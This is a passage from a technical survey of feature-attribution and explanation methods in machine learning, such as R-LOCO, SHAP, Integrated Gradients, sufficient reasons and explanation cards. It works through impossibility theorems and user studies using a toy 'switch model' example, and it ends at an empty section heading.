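GADGET also worked on a small neural network trained on 500 simulated cases, in which one input raised the output when a second input was positive and lowered it otherwise. The first input's overall partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but GADGET split the data on the second input at almost exactly zero. An earlier approach clusters the curves for individual cases and then looks for a feature that explains the clusters. *REPID* (2022), the forerunner of GADGET, shows that such clusters can still mix curves of quite different shapes.

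Herbinger and colleagues proved that GADGET eventually removes all disagreement between curves if it can split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest. However, this could take 1,024 regions for the model with ten switches. They suggest stopping early when a user wants a readable result, which leaves some disagreement.

**R-LOCO.** *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) argues that regional summaries should replace local attributions. It criticizes SHAP for the problem seen in the switch model, where B got 1.25 points for a prediction it could not have changed. Assuming independent inputs, the paper derives a formula for the SHAP values of any model that applies a different linear rule in each region. The formula includes coefficients from other regions, so an input can get credit for a prediction even if the rule that produced the prediction ignores that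 input.

Amoukou and Brunel describe such inputs as irrelevant both locally and globally, but by "globally irrelevant" they mean only that an input is not used to define the regions. It may still have a coefficient in another region, as B does. The same formula gives exactly zero to an input that no region uses.

Giving B credit makes sense when comparing this prediction with the average over all inputs, but it misleads someone who only wants to know what determined the prediction.

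R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates) works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the features, and then one more model for each feature, with that feature left out.
2. For each case, calculate how much worse the prediction gets without each feature: Δⱼ = V(f(x), y) − V(f₋ⱼ(x), y). Here y is the correct output, f₋ⱼ is the model without feature j, and V is a score that is higher for better predictions.
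3. Cluster the cases that have similar lists of losses.
4. Average the losses within each cluster, and use these averages to explain every case in it.

A new case joins the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original data. As written, the rule sums the distances to all of a cluster's members instead of averaging them, which favours small clusters.

In the switch model, when G is 0, leaving out A gives a squared error of 25 and leaving out B gives none. Leaving out G gives an error of 25 if A and B differ and none if they are the same. Two clusters recover the split on G, and every case with G at 0 gets scores of 25 for A, 0 for B and 12.5 for G. The score for B is correct, but G gets 12.5 even when A and B are equal and G has no effect, because all cases in a cluster share one explanation.

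Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three artificial models with built-in switches. The table shows how many of the inputs in use, excluding the switches, each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Linear rules | Curved rules | Rules with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| The same losses averaged over all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
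| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO's results depend mainly on finding the right regions, and these models suit it because their regions are clear. The 41% for SHAP is also surprisingly low. In the model with linear rules, all inputs range from −1 to 1. A used input has a SHAP value of 0.75 times its own value, and an unused input from the other rule has 0.25 times its value. If the switch is left out, ranking these exact values by size should find about 80% of the used inputs. Something else in the experiment probably lowered SHAP's score.

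The paper also proves that R-LOCO's scores do not depend on coefficients from other regions, provided each cluster lies within one true region. The proof covers only inputs that do not define the regions. It could not cover a switch like G, because G's importance comes from the difference between the rules.

R-LOCO measures how much a feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction. An applicant could learn that income was important but not whether it helped. The missing sign also affects the clustering. If a model outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative, the losses look the same on both sides, so R-LOCO cannot separate them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences to the lists.

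R-LOCO needs only a fixed dataset with the model's predictions, so an auditor who cannot query the model could still use it. But the losses come from newly trained models, which may not work the same way as the original.

On real data, Amoukou and Brunel replaced the features each method ranked highest with zero and measured how much the error rose. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On a California dataset, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly ahead after that. Zero may be an unusual value for some features, so this is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Once trained, R-LOCO explained the California cases in 0.03 seconds, compared with 20.7 seconds for SHAP, but training took 33.5 seconds.

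### Additive models

For one family of models, local and global explanations do not conflict. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

If the income curve is at +3 for an income of 30,000, income adds 3 points for everyone who earns that amount. Together, the curves are a complete global explanation, and reading each curve at one person's feature values gives an exact local one. Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP with marginal averaging all recover these curves, apart from a constant shift.

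The price is that no feature can change the effect of another. The best additive fit to the switch model is again 5 × A + 5 × B. Some additive models also allow terms for pairs of features, which a person can read as a small grid or coloured chart. Two such terms are enough to describe the switch model exactly:

f = 10A − 10AG + 10BG

Terms for pairs of features soon become inadequate as interactions involve more features. If two on/off switches choose among four inputs, a model built from single features and pairs accounts for 75% of the variance. With ten switches choosing among 1,024 inputs, it accounts for about 1%.

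The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Schwalbe and Finzel list the right to an explanation and the effects of opaque models on society among her motives. She also argued that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She maintained that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are tables with meaningful columns.

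An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, which is one reply to the claim that every post hoc explanation must be false. For example, "The output is 10 because G is 0 and A is 1" is true of the switch model, although it does not reproduce the whole model. This reply does not help a user who cannot tell which explanations are true.

The other reply concerns accuracy, where the evidence depends on the type of data. Rudin's case is strong for tabular data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia using an additive model with pairwise interaction terms, and it did about as well as a random forest. Its curves also showed that the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients had received more intensive care, so using the model to decide whom to admit could have been dangerous.

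Images are harder, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. A heatmap of these scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed. BagNet's five best guesses included the right object for about 88% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, which was only a few points below standard networks of the time. Because a deep network still computes each patch's score, the user can see which patches counted but not why.

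An additive model of text gives each word the same effect wherever it appears, so it cannot handle "not good" without a term for that pair of words. It can still do well at sorting documents by topic. But no additive model comes close to a large language model at writing or answering questions, so choosing an interpretable model for those tasks means giving up most of what the language model can do.

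### What users do with each kind

Local explanations often do little to help users predict a model's behaviour on new cases. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps helped people learn about some features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

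*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested explanations on 173 people, with about 25 in each group. Participants guessed how a model would classify a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident. No explanation improved their guesses, but their edits lowered the model's confidence more when they had global explanations of a BERT model or the coefficients of a logistic regression.

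Showing people both local and global explanations may help with some tasks and not with others. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of 30 people each, using a system that recommends research papers. Having both kinds seemed to help people explain how to improve the recommendations. But global explanations alone seemed better for spotting wrong recommendations efficiently, perhaps because people had less to read. The studies were small, so these differences are only suggestive.

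People sometimes prefer a kind of explanation that they understand less well. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), participants understood global explanations less well than local ones, but many still preferred the global ones, which were longer. Experts who reviewed a refused loan application for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) preferred local explanations, which they found clearer and more intuitive.

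Readers can also mistake a global explanation for a local one. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) saw overall feature importance scores and wrongly inferred from them whether a feature had raised or lowered a particular prediction. The explanations were accurate and easy to read, which may have made people more confident in conclusions the scores did not support.

*Explaining Models* (2019) found that local explanations were better than global ones at exposing unequal treatment of different cases. Global explanations made people more confident that they understood the model and generally made it seem fairer. This impression of fairness could be a disadvantage in an audit, since a model that is fair on average may still treat some groups badly.

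Studies may disagree partly because they use different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that global explanations helped in tasks such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend, where users wanted to know the effect of each variable. Global explanations added work without improving performance in tasks where users could check a prediction by reading the text it was based on.

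## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Data scientists who run two explanation methods on the same prediction often get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because the methods use different scales. They said two methods disagreed when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

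Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. Disagreement was worse on text than on tables. For a network that sorts news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. This is a strict measure, since chance alone would give about 2%. On images, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same patches, had a correlation of 0.90.

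Few people had a good way to settle these conflicts. In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a prediction about a criminal defendant. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two, but gradient × input only 7% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, and how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear approach.

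A disagreement does not show that either method is wrong, because the two may measure different things. Several theorems now make this precise.

### Eight methods as one calculation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the original model f around an input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

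Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. G is the family of allowed explanations, and the loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on the altered input. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with noise) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
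| Plain gradient | Noise added, shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by a number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Change in output |

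SmoothGrad is an example of how the proofs work. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so fitting one to f's slopes on the noisy copies means choosing a single slope. The average of f's slopes minimizes the average squared distance to them, and SmoothGrad is defined as that average.

The table partly explains the disagreement. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The two methods in each pair alter the input in the same way. Methods from different pairs agreed much less.

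Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not fit this framework. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, can give different results for two networks that compute the same function, so their results depend on more than the function.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation of this kind is accurate in every neighbourhood if the model is more complex than the explanations allowed. They measure the gap between the model and the family G by the smallest worst-case error that any member of G can achieve:

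d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of the error of g at x

According to the theorem, any explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error that reaches at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the explanation has to be a straight line. The best line very close to x = 1 is the tangent, 2x − 1. Its error is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², which is at most 0.01 for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 but grows to 1 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 4. Over the range from 0 to 2, the line with the smallest worst-case error is 2x − 0.5. It is never off by more than 0.5, but it is off by that much at x = 1, where the tangent is exact. A user has to choose between the two lines based on which inputs matter.

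For any explanation, the error at the input where it is most wrong is at least d(f, G), because no member of G has a smaller worst-case error. The proof then uses the straight line from x₀ to that input as a new neighbourhood.

This rules out a best explanation for all purposes, but only in a limited sense. The bad neighbourhood may contain inputs that never occur, so a user may not care about it. A method can still find the best explanation for a neighbourhood and loss that the user has specified.

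The theorem also sets no limit when G contains the model, because d(f, G) is then zero. For example, the tangent to 3x + 2 is correct everywhere. G also contains the switch model if it allows terms for pairs of features. The theorem therefore limits what a simple language can express about a more complicated model. For a large neural network, a language rich enough to contain the whole model might be no easier to read than the network.

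Han and colleagues use this exception as a test of whether a method can recover a model that is itself linear, as it should. With continuous inputs, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the model's weights. The other five methods instead return each weight multiplied by the input's value, which is the feature's contribution to the output. Methods that switch features on and off can also miss a feature. If the output is sin(πx) and x is 3, they compare x = 3 with x = 0. The output is 0 at both, so they give the feature zero importance, although a small change to x would change the output.

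The choice of neighbourhood also affects evaluations. On a network that predicted life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A benchmark that replaces features with zeros therefore favours methods that work in a similar way.

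### Attributions and nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a positive attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not, in general, imply that increasing the feature would raise the model's output. A loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for income therefore cannot safely conclude that a higher income would raise the score.

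Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the input x, averaging the gradient along the way:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the switch model at A=0, B=1, G=1, with all zeros as the baseline, B and G rise together from 0 to 1 along the path. The slope for B is 10 × G, so it rises from 0 to 10 and averages 5, as does the slope for G. Integrated Gradients gives B and G 5 each and A nothing, which adds up to the output of 10. Gradient × input uses only the slopes at the end of the path, so it gives B and G 10 each, for a total of 20.

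The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the one the method would give for that feature's function alone.

Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a model with one feature, however, completeness fixes the attribution as the difference between two outputs, and this difference contains no information about the slope at the input. Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, with an income of 20,000 as the baseline:

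| Income | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 55 | 70 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| 41,000 | 60.5 | 59 |

Income has an attribution of +10 in both models, but an extra 1,000 of income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input, and may apply any rule to the attributions. The rule's specificity is its chance of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case over all models that rise there. Its sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering "falls", in the worst case over all models that fall. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "falls" gets 0 and 1. Every rule that ignores the attributions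 has a total of exactly 1. The theorem is that rules based on complete and linear attributions can't do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any behaviour near the input can occur together with any attribution. They keep the model as it is near the input and change it elsewhere until its average over the baseline produces the attribution they want. This lets them build two models with the same attribution, one rising near the input and one falling, so no rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart. The same argument works for other questions, such as whether the model responds to a feature at all.

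The proof assumes a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood and a family of models flexible enough to bend in this way. ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, are not. The theorem applies to exact SHAP values, so computing them more accurately would not help.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and measured how the output changed. They tried to predict from the attributions alone which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

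SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests are less informative because they were about single pixels instead of patches.

Even in these failures, SHAP's values correctly divide the gap between a prediction and the average. The mistake is to read them as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed, which SHAP was not designed to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. The SHAP value of zero for G in the switch model could mislead a reader in the same way.

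A user with a specific question can instead query the model directly. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, they change the feature by small random amounts and check whether the output ever moves by more than a set threshold. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing a real effect falls towards zero as the number of trials grows. Without such a limit, the output could spike in a narrow range between the tested values, however many the user tests.

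The number of queries needed depends heavily on how many features the user tests together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Five queries would be enough under the same conditions by their formula for one feature. This approach works on any model, but the user needs a precise question and permission to query the model many times.

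### When an explanation adds information

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they describe the model's response to a small enough change. But the gradient does not show how small the change has to be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for several kinds of explanation.

Günther and colleagues begin with everything the user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. This knowledge defines a set of possible models. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over the choice of a random sample of inputs, the remaining models can label that sample in fewer ways than before. Otherwise, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model labels other inputs.

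By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could be of any depth. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", for which the model makes the same prediction on most of the inputs the rule covers. The results also hold for users who receive any finite number of explanations.

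The same explanations become informative when the user also knows that the model is simple enough. For SHAP and anchors, a limit on the tree's depth can be enough. For counterfactuals, a limit on how fast the output changes can be enough, and for gradients, a limit on both the slope and the curvature.

The earlier example of x² shows how a limit on curvature lets a gradient guarantee a range for nearby values. A user who knows only that f(1) = 1 and that the slope there is 2 cannot work out f(1.1), because the curve could bend sharply just after 1. If the user also knows that the slope never changes faster than 2 per unit, then f(x) must lie within (x − 1)² of the tangent, so f(1.1) must be between 1.19 and 1.21.

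Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data. They conjecture more broadly that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. Their definition of "informative" is easy to meet, since an explanation can meet it while ruling out very little. An explanation that does not meet it could still help someone find a bug, but it cannot support a firm conclusion about another input.

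### Features that act together

Attributions that give each feature its own number have a further limit when features act together. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, studied networks that build each prediction as a sum of contributions from features or groups of features. To measure how well the contributions describe a target function, they start with every feature at zero and insert some of them. The insertion error is the gap between the real change in output and the sum of the contributions inserted:

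Error(S) = | f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ over the groups i that lie wholly within S |

Here x_S keeps the input's values for the features in S and sets the others to zero, and αᵢ is the contribution of group i. The total error adds this up over every possible S.

For the switch model at A=1, B=1, G=1, the smallest total error possible with separate scores is 20, and giving A a score of 10 and the others zero achieves it. Scoring the right groups reduces the error to zero. The group scores in the table are 10 for A alone, −10 for A with G, and 10 for B with G.

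| Features inserted | Actual output | Sum of separate scores | Sum of group scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and G | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B and G | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 |

You et al. proved a lower limit on the total error of explanations that score each feature separately, for functions that add two overlapping products of features. In their calculations, this limit grew exponentially with the number of features. They also proved that scoring m groups of features is enough to bring the error to zero for any polynomial with m terms.

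The limit in the first result comes from features that multiply each other in the function, so it applies even if the features are statistically independent. The paper describes it as a limit for correlated features, but the proof doesn't involve correlation in the data.

This rules out exact scores for separate features in such functions but allows exact scores for groups of features. The difficulty is then that there can be many groups, and they have to be found. The switch model has three terms when written as a polynomial, but the version with ten switches has 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

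You et al.'s method uses at most 20 groups of input features. One trained component selects the groups for each input, an existing network makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the input hidden, and another trained component weights each prediction. The explanation is exact for the combined model, but it may not describe how the existing network handles the whole input, because the combined model can make different predictions.

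Correlation in the data causes a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some of them carry nearly the same information. Suppose two features are always equal, and two equally accurate models each use a different one. A faithful ranking puts the feature that the model uses ahead of the other, so the order can change when someone retrains the model. Using the same order for both models would be stable but wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. An analyst can still give an honest answer by reporting the two features as a group or leaving their order open.

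### Sufficient reasons for one prediction and for all

Some explanations list features instead of scoring them. A sufficient reason is a set of features that, once fixed, determines the prediction regardless of the other features' values. For A=1, B=0, G=0 in the switch model, A and G together are a sufficient reason. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that does this for every input. In the switch model, it has to include all three features, because B matters when G=1 and A matters when G=0.

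It would be natural to expect that explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that this depends on the model. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason when all inputs are yes/no:

| Model | For one prediction | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Fast | coNP-complete |
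| Decision trees | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Computer scientists do not expect fast general methods for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems to exist, and they believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

A small scorecard shows why linear models are easier to explain one case at a time. Suppose a lender scores applicants on four yes/no features, where a yes earns 10, 6, 4 or 1 points, and approves anyone with at least 12. To explain the approval of someone who answered yes to everything, an analyst fixes the features with the largest contributions until the rest can no longer change the decision. The first two give 16 points, so they are enough.

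To find a global reason, the analyst has to check whether the one-point feature could ever change the result. It could only do so if the other features can add up to exactly 11, one point below the pass mark. They cannot, because 10, 6 and 4 are all even, so the global reason omits the feature. If the pass mark were 11, the others could add up to 10, and the global reason would have to include it. With hundreds of features, checking whether some combination reaches an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard.

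In decision trees and neural networks, a single prediction can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a model outputs yes when at least 10 of 20 features are present, and an input has all 20. Any 10 of them form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 equally short reasons. In less regular models, the reasons differ in length, and finding the shortest can require an enormous search.

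Bassan and colleagues proved that every model whose output varies has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning one from which no feature can be removed. An analyst can find it by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, in any order. This takes only one check per feature, though each check may still be very slow for a neural network.

They also proved a link between the two kinds of explanation. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change a particular prediction when their values change. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues give an example with three contrastive reasons:

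{1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {4, 5, 6}

No single feature appears in all three, but the set {2, 4} contains at least one feature from each. The list is simplified, because in a real model whose minimal global reason is {2, 4}, features 2 and 4 would each also be listed as a contrastive reason alone. Every feature in the minimal global reason can change some prediction by itself.

In the switch model, A, B and G can each change a prediction alone, so the global reason must contain all three. More generally, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a global sufficient reason often includes nearly every feature, because it can leave out only those that never affect any prediction. Such a reason is correct and may be quick to find, but it explains very little.

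Their solution is to relax the requirement. Pick an input at random, keep some of its features and draw the others again. The kept features are a global sufficient reason at the 75% level if the prediction stays the same at least 75% of the time on average. For the switch model, the averages are:

| Features kept | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| G | 50% |
| A or B | 62.5% |
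| Any two | 75% |
| All three | 100% |

The relaxed version allows shorter explanations, but there may be several of them. At the 75% level, any two features will do.

Averaging over all inputs also makes the search manageable, because keeping more features never lowers the average. An analyst can therefore remove features one at a time and stop when no further removal is possible. For a single prediction, however, keeping another feature can make the output less likely to stay the same. For example, the input A=1, B=0, G=0 gives an output of 10. Redrawing every feature at random gives 10 half the time, but keeping B at 0 and redrawing the others gives 10 only a quarter of the time.

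In the 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues use this difference to prove that a minimal global reason of this kind can be found in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, as long as the averages are taken over a fixed dataset. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. "Minimal" means that no feature can be removed from the set, though a different set may be smaller.

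This method is faster, but its guarantee covers only an average over the chosen dataset. In the switch model, keeping A and G meets the 75% level, but it preserves the prediction every time when G is 0 and only half the time when G is 1. An auditor who reported only the 75% would miss that the explanation is unreliable for half of the inputs.

### Explanations with a stated range

None of these theorems rules out a method that works on many models and data types, provided that each explanation is accompanied by the question it answers and the inputs for which it holds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every attribution depends on choices such as the baseline or how the method alters the input, and that analysts should report these choices with the scores.

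*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state the range of cases it covers. In its example, a lender advises a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in the bank to reapply with $14,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money, but a correct counterfactual explanation guarantees neither.

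Günther and colleagues wrote a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. On it, they advise an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. They add that any larger amount will also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that housing and other loans make no difference. They warn that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

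An analyst can work out this range from the branches of a decision tree, but for a neural network must prove that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the decision. Bassan and colleagues list that check as coNP-complete even for a single prediction in the 2024 paper, so a card for a large network may have to cover a narrower range or offer a weaker guarantee.

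## What a method covering every case would have to do

A universal method would have to meet seven requirements. Each responds to a way existing methods fail, and researchers can test for each. One requirement is to state which cases an explanation covers, as a lender can do on Günther and colleagues' explanation card.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Units that mean something in every data type | Ask users what each unit is, without help from the developers |
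| Only the access that every model allows | Run the method with nothing but inputs and outputs |
| Local and global accounts that agree | Derive single-case explanations from the global one and compare them with the local ones |
| A stated region of validity | Draw new inputs from the region and count the failures |
| Faithfulness | Explain models whose workings are known in advance |
| Affordable cost | Count model runs and hours, including set-up for each new model |
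| Usefulness to people | Compare how well people do a task with and without the explanation |

A method covering every case would have to work without gradients or access to the model's internals, because tree ensembles have no useful gradients and outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's model. The time available for explanations depends on the job. A lender may have to explain thousands of refusals a day, while an auditor can spend a week on one model.

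The next table rates five families of methods in their usual form. The ratings are judgements drawn from separate studies, and some are open to dispute.

| | LIME | SHAP | Heatmaps | Sparse autoencoders | Additive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units** | Partly: someone must choose the pieces | Partly: grouping the pieces changes the scores | Partly: cannot show a frequency or a delay | Partly: many features lack a clear label | Partly: a column has a fixed meaning but a pixel does not |
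| **Access** | Yes: inputs and outputs are enough | Yes, but the fast versions need trees or network layers | No: most need gradients or layers | No: need a network's internal activity | No: replace the model instead of explaining it |
| **Local and global** | No: separate fits need not add up to a rule | Partly: averages hide interactions | No: averaging blurs objects that change position | Partly: features are shared, but their connections vary by prompt | Yes: both come from the same curves |
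| **Region** | No: a kernel width guarantees nothing | No: a score for one input has no stated range | No: a gradient holds only for changes of unknown size | No: an attribution graph covers one prompt | Yes: the curves apply to every input |
| **Faithfulness** | Mixed: depends on the pieces and the neighbourhood | Mixed: exact values can still mislead about small changes | Mixed: depends on the method and the network | Partly: experiments confirm some features | Yes: the explanation is the model |
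| **Cost** | Partly: often thousands of model runs per case | Partly: fast for trees, slow for most networks | Yes: often one backward pass | No: a new network usually needs a new dictionary | Yes: nothing extra after training |
| **Usefulness** | Partly: helped people pick the better classifier | Unclear: popular but easy to misread | Little: barely helped people predict outputs | Unclear: helps researchers form hypotheses | Partly: exposed a dangerous error about asthma |

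Combining two families of methods doesn't preserve the strengths of both. An additive model fitted to another model's outputs would need only that model's inputs and outputs, and its local and global explanations would agree. But it would be a surrogate, so its curves could misrepresent the original model.

### How to test breadth

A fair test of a method's breadth would present one known rule in several data types and build it into several kinds of model. The switch model's three inputs could be columns in a table, patches in an image, words in a sentence or stretches of a time series. A tree ensemble, a convolutional network and a transformer could each compute the output. In every combination, the correct explanation would be that G selects between A and B.

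Researchers would need to fix the method's settings in advance, or count the work of adjusting them as part of the effort the method requires. They should report the worst result as well as the average. They would also have to check each model on altered inputs, since a network can follow a rule on ordinary inputs and behave differently on the ones an explanation method creates.

The benchmark in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* comes close to this design. It measures the true importance of part of an input by altering that part and recording how much the model's output changes:

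- **Images:** remove a part, such as the beak or a wing, from the silhouette of an artificial bird.
- **Time series:** trace the bird's outline as a sequence of distances from its centre, with up to 1,251 points, before and after removing the part.
- **Tables:** lower one of three features by a hundredth of its range.

The scores below measure the overlap between the importance a method assigned and the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the benchmark did not include that combination.

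| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

No method did well on every data type it was tested on, and only LIME and KernelSHAP were tested on all three here. The ranking on images also depended on the measure. On a second measure, which checks whether a method scores important pixels above randomly chosen ones, LIME came first with 0.93 and KernelSHAP second with 0.85. The three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and guessing gives 0.5. LIME and KernelSHAP used superpixels that separated the bird from the background, but they still gave the wrong importance to the bird's parts.

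The plain gradient scores 0.98 on tables, but the benchmark favors it there by defining importance as the effect of a very small change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Lowering each feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.02 and 0.01, so the first feature has two thirds of the importance. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the features 0.2 and 0.9, so the second has about four fifths. Both calculations are correct, but Integrated Gradients would score only 0.52.

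The benchmark therefore tests different things on different data, since removing a wing is a much larger change than lowering a feature by a hundredth. Its image and table models are neural networks, while its time-series model feeds the results of many random filters into a linear classifier and was much less accurate than the other two. A method's score could change from one column to the next because of the data, the model or the size of the alteration.

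KernelSHAP's failure on time series is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that it failed because it treated every reading as a separate feature and because they gave it too little comparison data. But LIME also ran with its default settings for tabular data and did far better, so treating each reading as a separate feature is probably not the whole reason.

### Twelve properties that conflict

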